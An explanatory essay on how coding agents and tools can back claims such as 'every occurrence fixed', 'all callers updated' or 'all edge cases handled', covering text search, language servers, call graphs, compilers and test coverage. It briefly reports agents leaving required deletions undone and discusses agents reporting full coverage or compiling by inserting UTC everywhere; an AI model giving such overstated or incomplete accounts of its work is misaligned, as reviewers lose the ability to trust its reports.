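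The search for missed occurrences has to suit the edit. Once the agent has renamed the definition, a language server can't find references to the old function, because it no longer exists, but a text search can still find the old name. If the agent has added a time-zone argument, a text search can't distinguish corrected calls from missed ones, because both contain `parse_date`. A syntax pattern for calls with exactly one argument should return no results if every call was corrected, but it doesn't match calls through an alias, which need a separate search.

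There is some evidence that agents leave behind things a residual search would catch. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave models 70 refactoring tasks, which ask an agent to reorganise code without changing what it does. On tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks. The researchers also had a model judge whether the agent had finished the reorganisation and removed the old code. With that requirement, the best score among the eight models in a shared harness fell to 38.6%.

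In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was instructed to replace two methods with a new one and explicitly to delete the old method `SetMain`. It added the new method but left `SetMain` and its supporting fields in place. A search for `SetMain` at the end would have found the leftover code.

Raghavendra and colleagues also report that even the best model missed call sites in a meaningful share of tasks, which *RefactorPlatform* (2026) calls "structural blindness". They checked whether the agent's patch touched every file that the reference solution changed, so they may have counted some valid alternative solutions as misses. Scores rose slightly on the largest tasks, many of which were mass renames. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

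Some systems repeat the search until it finds nothing new. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026) describes one that starts from a developer's rename, follows the flow of data and control to other files, makes related renames there and then searches again from those. It stops when a round adds no files. By then this method has nothing more to find, but the system can still miss files that are related only by a concept or a naming convention.

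### Agents with `grep` and with a language server

Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, gave agents both kinds of tool. The study is mainly about token use, but two of its experiments are relevant to completeness. In one, agents listed every call site of a function, and in the other they renamed a function used in several files.

The study is small and preliminary. The main listing experiment covered five functions from `requests`, a popular Python library for fetching web pages, and the renaming experiment covered six, with two or three runs of each task. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, and the library was probably in their training data.

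Xu scored the lists by recall (the share of true sites that the agent listed) and precision (the share of listed sites that were true).

| Tool | Listing: recall | Listing: precision | Renaming: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grep` | 0.67 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Language server, returning locations only | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Language server, also returning nearby lines of code | not tested | not tested | 0.83 |

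About a quarter of the sites that agents listed with `grep` were wrong, because the name also appeared in comments and strings or belonged to something else. How often this happens depends on the name. In another library, precision with `grep` ranged from 0.07 for a function called `parseAccept` to 1.00 for one called `decodeBase64`. With the language server, agents listed no false sites in the main experiment, but they still listed only about two-thirds of the true ones, and giving them both tools didn't help.

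Xu concludes that the agents weren't thorough enough and that no search tool can fix this, but the scores may have another explanation. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and the much weaker Haiku 4.5 all averaged 0.706 for precision and recall combined when they used `grep`, and three such different models are unlikely to be equally careless. A mismatch between the question and the answer key could produce this result. The key consisted of the references that pyright, a Python language server, returned. If those included import lines, for instance, an agent that correctly listed only calls would have lost marks for leaving them out. The figure of 0.66 is therefore weak evidence about how many call sites agents miss.

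Agents with `grep` succeeded at every rename. The paper's abstract gives a failure rate of three-quarters for the language server that returned only locations, but the results table and the text beside it give one-third. When the server also returned nearby lines of code, the failure rate was one-sixth.

One of the missed sites was a comment that mentioned a function called `default_hooks`. The server correctly returned all six references to the function but not the comment, so the old name stayed there. The program would still have run, but Xu counted this as a failure because the test for success included a text search for the old name. If this happened in every run of that task, it explains the whole one-sixth, and the agents that saw nearby lines didn't miss any references in the code.

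Agents with `grep` seemed to find only two-thirds of the sites when listing them but every one when renaming, partly because the two tasks were scored differently. Xu scored the lists with a language server and the renames partly with a text search, and each tool did best when scored by a tool of its own kind. A match in a comment counted as an error in the listing task but had to be changed in the renaming task.

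The tasks also differ in a way that matters outside the experiment. An unfinished rename leaves evidence, because the old name still turns up in a search and the program may fail to load. The agent can keep searching and editing until nothing is left. An incomplete list gives no such sign: if it contains nine of 14 call sites, nothing about it looks unfinished. An agent that has to list call sites can get some of the same benefit by searching again in a different way and comparing the results. (The two experiments used different functions and counted sites differently, so the size of the gap means little.)

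Xu's most practical finding is that language servers can miss references until they have loaded the whole project. When Xu asked pyright for references to a function straight after starting it, and again after 40 seconds, it returned only the definition. It returned 14 results once Xu had opened all the source files. A TypeScript server behaved similarly for a function used in 108 files, until it finished indexing about ten seconds later. An agent that asks too early gets a valid answer with no error message, and could easily conclude that the function is unused and safe to delete. A quick `grep` for the name would show that something was wrong.

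### Google's 64-bit migration

Text search is much less useful when the code that has to change doesn't contain the name. Google had this problem with the numbers that identify users, campaigns and other items in its advertising business. Many were 32-bit integers, which can't go above 2,147,483,647, and Google expected to run out. Nikolov and Taneja (2024) say in *Accelerating code migrations with AI* that the identifiers appeared in tens of thousands of places across thousands of files.

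An earlier migration of a single identifier had taken about two years. Developers found its uses with regular expressions (patterns for matching text) and edited them by hand. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, explain what went wrong with the example of a toy shop, where each toy has a `toy_id`. One line of the shop's program reads the first bit of the number to tell when the toy was made:

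`firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 31)`

In a 64-bit number the first bit is at position 63, so the 31 has to become 63. A search for `getToyId` finds this line, but the match doesn't show that the 31 needs changing. If nobody changes it, the program still compiles and gives wrong answers. Searching for the number 31 across Google's code would be impractical. A search for `toy_id` also returns unrelated fields such as `toy_id_processed`, and somebody has to check each one.

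The newer system starts from the identifier's definition and uses Kythe to find every direct reference, then references to those references, and so on to a distance of five. In the toy shop, the method that contains the line above is at distance two, and a method that calls it is at distance three. The result includes many places that don't need to change. Ziftci and colleagues chose this superset to avoid missing places that do.

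The system then sorts the places into four categories:

| Category | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Not migrated | places that certainly need changing, such as a test that uses the ID -5, which fits in 32 bits |
| Irrelevant | places that certainly don't, such as a class definition or a test that already uses a larger number |
| Relevant | places that use the ID but that no rule can decide, such as the line with the 31 |
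| Left over | everything else, until a developer decides |

A language model edits the files that contain places categorized as "not migrated" or "relevant". It receives the whole file, so it can also change lines that the search didn't pick out. The system discards an edit if the code no longer compiles or a test fails, and developers review the rest. Over twelve months, three developers used the system to migrate 39 identifiers through 595 code changes. The model at least drafted about three-quarters of those changes.

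The search and sorting run again every night until no places remain to migrate. This is a residual search over references instead of text. Because each run covers the current code, it should also catch new uses other developers have added since the last run.

When the list is empty, the result still depends on where the search stopped. Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge that the system can miss references more than five steps away, where the list grows long and few of the places matter. That cutoff is a choice, and *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes the same migration with a search that repeats three times, calling its result a "best effort" superset. The paper also mentions identifiers that a program saves as text far from where it uses them, which a chain of references may never reach.

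Google considered a more exact analysis of how data flows through the code, but decided it would take too many resources and be too hard to maintain. Instead, it relied on tests to catch what the search missed. For the two most widespread identifiers, it also released the changes slowly and watched for problems. At the end, it would be accurate to claim that every place within five steps of the definition has either changed or doesn't need to, but the search can't support the broader claim that "every use of the identifier is now 64-bit."

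### When the occurrence is a mistake

Human developers miss related places too. *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes* (Ramadhanty, Pârtachi and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,428 cases from 17 open-source Apache Software Foundation projects in which developers had linked a bug fix to the earlier change that caused the bug. In 1,109 of them (45.7%), the fix changed a file that the earlier change had left alone, even though the file already existed. The researchers assume that the first developer overlooked it. About half of these incomplete changes missed a single file, and 89.4% missed five or fewer.

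The 45.7% figure can't be the share of all changes that are incomplete, as the paper sometimes describes it, because every change in the sample had already caused a bug. Only 2.58% of the closed bug reports had the links needed to enter the sample. A fix may also touch an extra file for reasons other than an earlier omission. The more useful result is that the omissions are small. If a developer updates twelve files and misses one, a reviewer who reads only those twelve will find nothing wrong.

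Ramadhanty and colleagues also tested searching a project's history, rather than its text or symbols, for files that people usually change together, such as a program and its build file. These patterns could have pointed to 69.7% of the missed files, but they also point to many files that don't need changing. When a bug came from a single earlier change, the first 20 suggestions included a missed file only about 39% of the time.

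In security, attackers look for the places that a fix missed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) reports that 25% of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to vulnerabilities that were already public. Stone (2022), also of Project Zero, counted at least nine variants of patched bugs among the 18 zero-days found in the first half of 2022. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports 17 variants among the 41 zero-days for the whole year.

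These are shares of the vulnerabilities that attackers used and someone detected, so they don't measure what share of security fixes are incomplete. Google also points out that the share of variants may have risen partly because researchers have become better at recognising them. Still, the figures show that a missed occurrence of a known bug is a realistic way for an attacker to get in.

Google calls a patch correct if it completely stops attackers from exploiting the bug, and comprehensive if it applies the fix everywhere it is needed. A patch can fail either test. Stone describes a Windows fix that blocked the route used in a demonstration of the attack but left the underlying fault, which attackers then reached another way. In WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, developers fixed a bug in 2013 and accidentally undid the fix in 2016, and attackers were exploiting the bug in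 2022. A 2013 report that the bug was gone could have been correct when it was written.

An example from Linux helps explain why no search pattern defines "the same bug". *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in the drivers for digital television receivers. Each driver receives a message that can hold six bytes and a number giving the message's length. Several accepted lengths of up to 15, so they could run past the end of the message. The fix replaced 15 with the message's real size.

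Other drivers had related faults. One rejected any length above four, although five and six are valid. At least five others didn't check the length at all. A text search for the comparison with 15 finds only the drivers with the original mistake. A syntax pattern for any comparison with the length would also find the driver that used four, but neither search would find the drivers that don't check the length.

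One bug doesn't determine which class of bugs it belongs to. This one could be an example of "the limit is 15", "the limit is wrong", "nothing keeps the length within six bytes" or "the driver trusts a length received from outside". In Stanley and Szabó's example of the empty bottles, several descriptions fitted equally well, but they all applied to the same bottles. The descriptions of this bug each apply to a different set of drivers, so which drivers stay vulnerable depends on the description chosen.

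Liu and colleagues tried to automate part of the search by comparing the structure of fixes. They processed the fixes for 1,615 Linux vulnerabilities, looked for ones that made the same edit in many similar components, and checked by hand whether any component still lacked the edit. They found two incomplete fixes. One was in the television drivers, and the other was a memory fix that developers had applied to twelve processor architectures in 2017. Developers added a thirteenth architecture in 2018 using code copied from before the fix, which brought the vulnerability back.

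An agent that has fixed one of these drivers can still make a checkable claim if it refers to a set of functions that a search can list instead of to the mistake. All the drivers receive their messages in the same data type, so the agent can use Find references to list the functions that use this type, then read each one to see whether it limits the length to six bytes. If they all do, it can report that "every function that receives this type of message now checks its length". This claim depends on the same assumptions as any claim about references, but it covers the drivers that never had a check, and a reviewer can repeat the search behind it, unlike with "I fixed every occurrence of the bug".

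## "All callers": what static analysis and compilers can settle

A reference search lists the places where code mentions a function. To list every place that can call it, a tool must also work out which function runs when a call doesn't name it. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, attempts this by building a call graph. Each node is a function, and an edge from one function to another means the first may call the second. If the graph contains every call that can happen, the edges leading into `parse_date` give a complete list of its callers.

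### How an analyser builds the graph, and how a caller escapes it

An analyser usually starts from the program's entry points, the functions where execution can begin, such as `main`. It finds the calls in each one and adds an edge to every function those calls might run. It then does the same for the functions it has just reached, and stops when it finds no new ones.

The hard part is working out what a call might run. `parse_date(text)` is easy, but for `parser(text)` the tool has to determine which functions the variable `parser` can hold. *JARVIS* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes how PyCG, a call-graph builder for Python, does this. PyCG records which names can refer to which others, following assignments from variable to variable, and repeats the process until nothing changes. Tracking variables and finding calls depend on each other, because `parser` often gets its value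 from the code that calls the function it is in. If the graph lacks that call, it may also lack the call made by `parser(text)`.

In this invented program, exactly one function calls `parse_date`:

```python
 1  class Importer:
 2      def __init__(self, parser):
 3          self.parser = parser
 4      def __enter__(self):
 5          self.rows = self.read()
 6          return self
 7      def __exit__(self, *error):
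 8          pass
 9      def read(self):
10          return []
11      @property
12      def due_dates(self):
13          return [self.parser(row["due"]) for row in self.rows]
14
15  class BankImporter(Importer):
16      def read(self):
17          return download_rows()
18
19  with BankImporter(parse_date) as importer:
20      print(importer.due_dates)
```

`due_dates` calls `parse_date` on line 13, but the name `parse_date` appears only on line 19, which passes the function along without calling it. Both `grep` and "find references" return line 19. If an agent adds a required time-zone argument to `parse_date`, line 13 breaks.

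A call graph should do better, but it has to get several calls right:

| Line | What runs | Why an analyser can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | `__enter__`, and later `__exit__` | Python runs both because of the word `with`; no code calls either by name |
| 5 | `BankImporter.read` | `BankImporter` overrides `read`, replacing the version on line 9, so the target of `self.read()` depends on the object's class |
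| 20 | `due_dates` | it is a property, a method that runs when code reads it like a stored value, so there are no parentheses |
| 13 | `parse_date` | the function arrived as a value, by way of the constructor and `self.parser` |

Reflection, the kind of lookup by name that `getattr` performs, is harder still. If line 19 read the class name from a settings file, even an analyser that tracked every value perfectly couldn't determine which class to follow.

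Sometimes a tool misses a call even though the function's name can be worked out from the program text. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) gives a short program that calls a function with `obj["My" + "Phone"]()`. A person can see that this means `MyPhone`, but the algorithm studied in the paper skips names that the code computes, so its call graph omits the call.

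### What Rice's theorem rules out

Better engineering can fix some of these misses but not all of them. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns yes-or-no questions about what a program does when it runs. Unless the answer is the same for every program, no algorithm can answer such a question correctly for all of them. Two lines are enough to show that calls are subject to the same limit:

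```python
run(other_program)
parse_date("2026-12-05")
```

The second line runs only if `other_program` finishes. An analyser that could always tell whether this call happens could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

So for some programs, a general analysis must miss calls that can happen, list calls that can't, or give no answer, and its designers can choose among these. A sound analysis misses no call that can happen, so for some programs it must list impossible calls or give no answer.

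Impossible entries do little harm to a claim about all callers because they only add some reading time, but a missing entry can leave a call that crashes.

The theorem doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to analyze, and it doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as which lines contain `parse_date`.

### Soundiness

Where a program looks up a class by a name it has computed, an analyser could avoid missing calls by adding call-graph edges to every class. Smaragdakis, a program-analysis researcher at the University of Athens, rejects this option in his lecture slides as too imprecise. The graph would fill with impossible calls, and following them all would also make the analysis very slow.

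Most tools therefore leave out the hardest features on purpose. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by Livshits and colleagues, calls such tools "soundy". A soundy analysis covers every possible behaviour of most language features but deliberately ignores some behaviour of a few that experts know to be difficult. For example, it might follow both branches of every `if` but treat JavaScript's `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code, as doing nothing unless it can work out the text in advance. Livshits and colleagues knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that didn't make such choices.

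Ignoring these features is fine for an editor's autocomplete, where a missing suggestion does little harm. But when an agent relies on the graph to say "all callers", the claim holds only if those features don't hide any callers. The manifesto complains that research papers often mention the ignored features only in passing, and that "sound except for X and Y" isn't much help if nearly every real program uses X and Y. An agent can at least check whether the project uses them by searching for `eval`, `getattr` and similar names, which takes seconds. Each match is a place where the graph may have a gap.

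### How much the graphs miss

Helm, Keidel and colleagues (2024) point out that it is generally impossible to obtain the true call graph of a real program. Most studies instead run the program, record the calls it makes and measure how many of them the static graph contains. Any recorded call that is absent from the graph is certainly a miss. This measure leaves out code that didn't run, so a graph can score 100% and still miss calls.

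For Java, Sui and colleagues ran the programs' own tests together with automatically generated ones. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020) reports a median recall of 0.884, so a typical graph lacked about one in nine of the methods that ran. The best available support for dynamic features raised the median to 0.935 but made the analysis much slower. Fewer of the misses came from reflective calls than from objects that native code (compiled code outside Java) had created or accessed and methods that the Java runtime calls itself, with no call site in the program.

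The share of calls found also depends on the tool. *Tai-e* (2022) reports that the Java analyser it presents, also called Tai-e, found 91.3% of call edges on average, while an older analyser, Doop, found 68.4%.

Android apps are much harder to analyze. Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, ran 13 tools on 1,000 apps and compared the resulting call graphs with what each app did during five minutes of random input. On average, the tools missed 61% of the methods that ran. One reason is that the Android framework calls much of an app's code. For example, when an app calls `execute()`, the framework runs the app's `doInBackground`, which no line of the app calls.

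Some of these failures come from how the tools were built rather than from Rice's theorem. Several tools read only the first of an app's code files, and one treated only threads as entry points. Samhi and colleagues contacted the developers, and all five who replied said that a complete call graph had never been their goal. The study's random input reached only 8% of an average app's methods, so the tools may also have missed many methods that the study couldn't detect.

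Two estimates of recall for PyCG, which builds call graphs for Python, differ considerably. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) reports an average of about 70%, measured against call graphs that PyCG's creators built by hand, spending about ten hours on each project. *DyPyBench* (Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel, 2024) found that PyCG's graphs contained only 49% of the call edges recorded during the tests of 39 projects.

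The lower figure understates how useful PyCG is for checking claims about "all callers". Of the called functions that PyCG missed, 59% were methods of Python's built-in types, such as `strip` for text, whose callers an agent is unlikely to be asked to update. Roughly another 12% counted as missed because the two tools gave the same function different names. Without these two groups, PyCG's share of called functions found would rise from 48.5% to about three-quarters, by a rough calculation from the published numbers, which is close to the figure from the hand-built graphs.

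The JavaScript study by Chakraborty and colleagues shows the trade-off. They recorded the calls in ten versions of a small to-do app and tested two variants of one algorithm. The variant that mostly ignores functions passed from one function to another found 37% of the calls, and the variant that follows them found 76%. But in the version built with React, a popular web framework, fewer than 5% of the calls listed by the second variant were among those recorded.

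An agent that can run the program can fill some of these gaps. *Heaps Don't Lie* (2019) describes taking a snapshot of a Java program's memory while it processes a small input, then giving the snapshot to the analyser. The resulting call graph contained almost all the calls recorded in a later run on a larger input, although the analyser had no data from that run.

### Running the functions that a tool calls "not reachable"

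Developers also use call graphs to shorten the long lists of possible vulnerabilities that security scanners produce. They often drop any finding in a function that the graph marks as "not reachable", meaning that no chain of calls from any entry point leads to it. This is a universal claim, so it is false if the function runs even once.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested such results from Joern, an open-source code-analysis tool, by running two Python programs: asciinema, which records terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which looks for a website's subdomains. In asciinema, 123 of the 134 functions were unreachable according to Joern's graph. The project's own integration script ran 86 of them, and extra scenarios written by the researchers raised the total to 113. In Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions classified as unreachable ran. The latest release of Joern, from October 2026, classified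 the functions the same way.

These error rates aren't typical. The researchers chose the two programs because Joern's graph disagreed with the hand-built one, and in small command-line tools a single gap near the entry point can make nearly every function look unreachable. This is largely what happened in asciinema. When it starts, it stores the class for the user's command (such as record or play) as a value, and later creates an object from that class and runs it. Joern didn't follow the value. Adding three missing edges there made 27 of the executed functions reachable. A fourth edge, for a function stored as a parameter's default value, added 23 more. These four edges account for 50 of the 113 wrong verdicts, but accounting for all of them took 50 edges.

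In small test programs, Joern missed `with` blocks and property reads, as one might expect, but it also had a more arbitrary gap. It connected `Api()` to the class's constructor but often missed the same call when the class had a lower-case name. In the two real programs, it missed nine of 11 constructor calls for lower-case classes and none of the seven for upper-case ones. A developer would be unlikely to state that a claim assumes every class name starts with a capital letter.

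The hand-built graphs had gaps too. Of the 66 asciinema functions that were unreachable in both Joern's graph and the hand-built one, 57 ran. The hand-built graph lacked 34 of the 145 direct calls that the researchers observed between its functions. Twenty-two of those were property reads or calls from `with` blocks, which its makers may not have counted as calls. The Sublist3r graph lacked 21 of 87, all of them calls to overriding methods, which certainly count. PyCG's 70% recall was therefore measured against an imperfect standard, and two graphs that agree may both miss the same calls.

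The researchers also tried a rule that changes a doubtful "not reachable" to "unknown". It applies if any of these is true:

- The function's name starts with an underscore, as private methods and special methods such as `__enter__` do.
- The target is a class with no reachable methods, or its name suggests that a framework uses it (for example, "plugin").
- The graph has no edges into or out of the target.
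- The graph has few edges in the target's file.
- The graph has almost no edges at all.

The rule changed 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, mostly because of the underscores. It left the property methods marked as unreachable because they had ordinary names. It also left most of the code behind asciinema's stored command class marked that way, because the missing edge was several calls away and nothing near the function looked odd. The rule recovered none of the five security findings in asciinema that Joern had marked as unreachable, although all five were in functions that ran.

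It is also unclear whether the rule can tell wrong verdicts from right ones. Only 15 of the "unreachable" functions in the two programs didn't run, too few to measure how often the rule casts doubt on a correct verdict. An agent that uses a graph like this can accurately report "Joern found no path to this function", but it needs other evidence to say "Nothing calls this function". Deleting the function based on the graph alone would be reckless.

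### Warnings where the graph is incomplete

Guessing from names and edge counts is a crude way to find gaps. The analyser's code often has a specific line where it skips a construct it can't handle, and a warning there would alert the user. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) describes CGRizz, a system built to add such warnings to the Java analysers WALA, Soot and OPAL.

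CGRizz first compares each analyser's graphs with calls recorded in real runs. For a missed call, a language-model agent reads the analyser's source and proposes a cause. In one case, OPAL could follow `Class.forName`, which looks up a class by name, only if the name was written out as a constant. The agents must then produce a small program that reproduces the miss, code that detects the pattern while the original program runs, and a warning at the responsible line of the analyser. CGRizz accepts the explanation only if all three agree. The researchers checked the 151 accepted explanations and found the cause correct in every one.

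A developer can use the finished warnings on new code without any test runs. In programs that CGRizz hadn't learned from, the warnings covered an estimated 74% of the missed calls for WALA, 82% for Soot and 92% for OPAL. Rafieian and colleagues made these estimates by grouping misses that seemed to have the same cause, and WALA's figure varied widely between groups of programs. When they ran the modified analysers on eight new programs, the warnings covered five of six causes of missed calls for WALA, nine of 12 for Soot and nine of 11 for OPAL.

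A run without warnings doesn't show that the call graph is complete. Some causes of missing calls produced no warning, and CGRizz deliberately leaves out methods that the Java runtime calls by itself. Sui and colleagues found that these methods are one of the main sources of missing calls. The rate of false alarms is also unknown, because a warning about a call that nobody observed might still be right.

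An agent that can't verify a claim about a program may be able to use the warnings to simplify the program until it can. The researchers gave a coding agent 47 of the warning reports and asked it to rewrite the program so that the analyser could follow it, for example by replacing a reflective lookup with an ordinary method call. In 30 cases the missed call appeared in the graph and the program still passed its tests. One of these changes recovered 31 calls.

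### Making the compiler list the callers

Statically typed languages, such as Java and Rust, have that kind of simplification built in. Their compilers check types before the program runs and reject code that fails the check, including some that would have worked. In return, the compiler reliably checks every ordinary call.

An agent can use the compiler to find callers. Suppose the billing package were in Java and the agent added a required time-zone parameter to `parseDate`. Every old call would have too few arguments, and the compiler would report each one as an error. The agent would fix those calls and recompile until no errors remained.

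This works even for a Java translation of the importer program. Line 19 passes `parseDate` to a constructor that takes a function with one parameter. Since `parseDate` now has two, the compiler reports an error there. The call is on a different line, but the agent can't fix the error properly without finding out what the importer does with the function.

When an agent uses compiler errors to find all callers, the evidence that it found them is a clean build at the end, since the first list of errors may be incomplete. Java's compiler prints only 100 errors by default, and compilers often don't check types while more basic errors remain. An agent that fixes the first 100 errors and stops may have fixed only some of the callers.

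A clean build shows that every call the compiler checked now passes a time zone, but not that any of those time zones is correct. An agent could get the code to compile by adding `UTC` everywhere, which would bring back the original bug in a new form.

Some changes produce no errors at all:

- **Optional parameters.** If the new parameter has a default value, every old call still compiles. The same happens in Java if the agent adds a second version of the method and keeps the old one. The agent can remove the default or the old version temporarily, collect the errors and then put it back.
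- **Changes of meaning.** If a number used to be in seconds and is now in milliseconds, the types are the same. In Google's migration to 64-bit identifiers, the line that tested bit 31 would have compiled without complaint. Renaming the function forces an error at every ordinary use.
- **Dynamic code.** The compiler doesn't check the arguments of a reflective call. In TypeScript, a value of type `any` switches off most checking wherever it goes.
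- **Callers outside the build.** The compiler reads only the files in the current build, which may exclude tests, code for other operating systems and every other repository. A Java plugin that somebody compiled last year will fail only when it tries to call the old method.

Python has no such compiler, but separate type checkers such as mypy can do some of the same checking. By default, mypy doesn't check the bodies of functions without type annotations, so a report that "mypy found no errors" may cover very little of an old codebase. The agent should find out how much mypy checked before relying on the result.

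When language models refactor code, they can break callers in ways a compiler can find. Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, had models rewrite 150 Java files from 15 projects, each several times, and examined 1,455 of the results. In 106 of them (7.3%), they detected at least one broken caller elsewhere in the project. Each rewrite covered only one file, so the models could not repair callers in other files. An agent that changes a public method and then compiles only the file it edited can also leave callers broken.

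### Checking that every case has a branch

Compilers can also settle some claims about cases. Suppose a Rust program describes a payment with a status that can be `Pending`, `Paid` or `Failed`, and a second value that is true if the payment came from abroad. A `match` expression chooses what to do:

```rust
match (status, foreign) {
    (Status::Paid, _)        => close(),
    (_, true)                => review(),
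    (Status::Pending, false) => remind(),
}
```

The underscore matches any value. Rust's compiler rejects the code, even though it looks reasonable, and reports that no branch covers `(Failed, false)`, a failed domestic payment.

The method behind this goes back to Luc Maranget's *Warnings for pattern matching* (2007). The algorithm checks whether any value would reach a catch-all branch added at the end. If one would, the earlier branches aren't exhaustive. The algorithm takes the possible statuses one at a time. For `Paid`, the first branch covers everything. For `Pending`, the second branch covers foreign payments and the third covers domestic ones. For `Failed`, the second branch covers foreign payments but no branch covers domestic ones, so a failed domestic payment would reach the catch-all.

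With three statuses and two possible origins, a person could check all six combinations by hand. The algorithm also works when there are infinitely many values. For example, two branches can cover lists of every length, because a list is either empty or has a first element. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the compiler compares the patterns with the type's definition and doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

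The check is most useful when the set of cases grows. If a developer adds a fourth status, `Refunded`, the next build fails at every `match` that has no branch for it. Once the build passes, the compiler has checked part of the claim "I updated every place that depends on the payment status". It has checked the `match` expressions, but not a line such as `if status == Paid`, which still compiles and may now do the wrong thing for refunds.

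A wildcard branch defeats the check. If a `match` ends with `_ => ignore()`, that branch handles `Refunded` and the compiler reports no error. Before adding a status, an agent can search for wildcards in every `match` on that type and replace them with the names of the existing cases. This isn't always possible, because a Rust library can mark a type as likely to gain new cases, and code outside the library must then include a wildcard.

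A branch can also exist without doing anything useful. Rust accepts `Status::Refunded => todo!()`, which stops the program with an error when a refund arrives. The compiler checks that every status has a branch, but checking that each branch does the right thing requires tests or a proof.

Other languages are less strict. Java requires its newer `switch` expressions to cover every case of an enumerated type, but a traditional `switch` statement can leave some out and will silently do nothing for them. In any language, the type covers only the values the program defines. If another company's payment service starts sending the word "disputed", the compiler can't detect it, and the outcome depends on the code that turns incoming text into a status.

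## "All edge cases": what coverage tools measure

A compiler can check that every payment status has a branch because the type definition lists the statuses, but no such list exists for the edge cases of `parse_date` or most other functions. An agent that reports "I handled all edge cases" has usually written some tests, and it may back the claim with a coverage figure, the share of the code that those tests ran. Whether the figure supports the claim depends partly on what the agent means by an edge case.

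### Three meanings of "edge case"

In software testing, an edge case is often a boundary value. Testers group inputs that the program should treat alike into classes, then pick values at and around the limits of each class. If an invoice becomes overdue after 30 days, they test 29, 30 and 31 days.

Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, turn this idea into mechanical rules for Java. A text argument should be null in one test and empty in another, and a number should be zero in one and negative in another. If the code compares a number with 5, the tests should include values below, at and above 5. These rules give a finite list of cases for any function, but another tester's rules would give a different list. The paper's list omits the largest possible integer and 29 February. It also takes its limits from the code, so if the programmer forgot the 30-day limit,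 the list omits it too.

An edge case can also be a condition that the specification names, such as "if the list is empty, return zero" or "if a local time occurs twice, use the earlier one". Of the three meanings, only this one can give a finite list that the developer and the agent agree on before the work starts. The specification may still omit something important, but anyone can read the list and add to it. Some conditions, such as "the amount is negative", cover many inputs, so one passing test only samples the condition.

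People often call an input an edge case because it broke the program. If edge cases are the inputs on which the program fails, "I handled all edge cases" can be true only when there are none, since a failing input hasn't been handled. The claim then means that the program is correct for every input. This definition is circular as a basis for checking, because the agent would have to know where the program fails before it could list the cases to check. The agent could instead mean the inputs that broke the previous version, but somebody would still have to find them all.

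### What each kind of coverage counts

A coverage tool lists parts of a program and records which of them the tests run. The kinds of coverage differ in which parts they list. This invented function charges a fee for late payment and doubles it for large invoices:

```python
def late_fee(days, exempt, amount):
    fee = 0
    if days > 30 and not exempt:
        fee = 25
    if amount > 1000:
        fee = fee * 2
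    return fee
```

| Criterion | Domain | What the tests must do | Tests needed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | the statements | run each one | 1 |
| Branch coverage | the outcomes of each decision | produce each one | 2 |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | the conditions within each decision | show that each can change the decision by itself | 3 |
| Path coverage | the routes from start to finish | follow each one | 4 |

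The single test `late_fee(40, False, 2000)` runs every statement. Adding `late_fee(10, False, 500)` makes both `if` decisions false, which completes branch coverage. Neither test has an exempt customer, so if the programmer had forgotten exemptions and written only `if days > 30`, both tests would still pass.

MC/DC requires a test such as `late_fee(40, True, 2000)`, which shows that the exemption alone can prevent the fee. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) notes that the avionics standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for an aircraft's most critical software. MC/DC takes far fewer tests than covering every combination of conditions. For a decision with ten conditions, it may need only 11 tests instead of 1,024.

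Path coverage needs four tests here because each of the two decisions can go either way. Ten independent decisions in a row would need 1,024 tests. A loop can make the number of paths unlimited, because repeating it twice is a different path from repeating it three times. Full path coverage is therefore rarely practical.

A figure of 100% does establish a universal claim, which for statement coverage is that every statement the tool listed ran at least once during the tests. Coverage doesn't measure whether the results were correct, so a test that calls `late_fee` without checking the answer gets as much coverage as one that checks it.

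A coverage tool's list of code to measure can also be incomplete. Unless the developer specifies which code to measure, Python's coverage.py leaves out files that the tests never loaded. An agent could therefore report 100% coverage for a package while one of its modules has no tests.

### Why full coverage can miss a case

The problem is easiest to see in a function with one line:

```python
def average(numbers):
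    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The test `average([4]) == 4` runs the only statement in `average`. The function has no decisions, so it has no branches or conditions to test and only one path. Statement, branch, condition and path coverage are therefore all complete, but `average([])` still crashes because it divides by zero.

Suppose the specification says that the average of an empty list should be zero, and an agent fixes the function:

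```python
def average(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The same test now runs only two of the three statements and takes one of the two branches. The fix has lowered coverage, and deleting the fix would bring it back to 100%.

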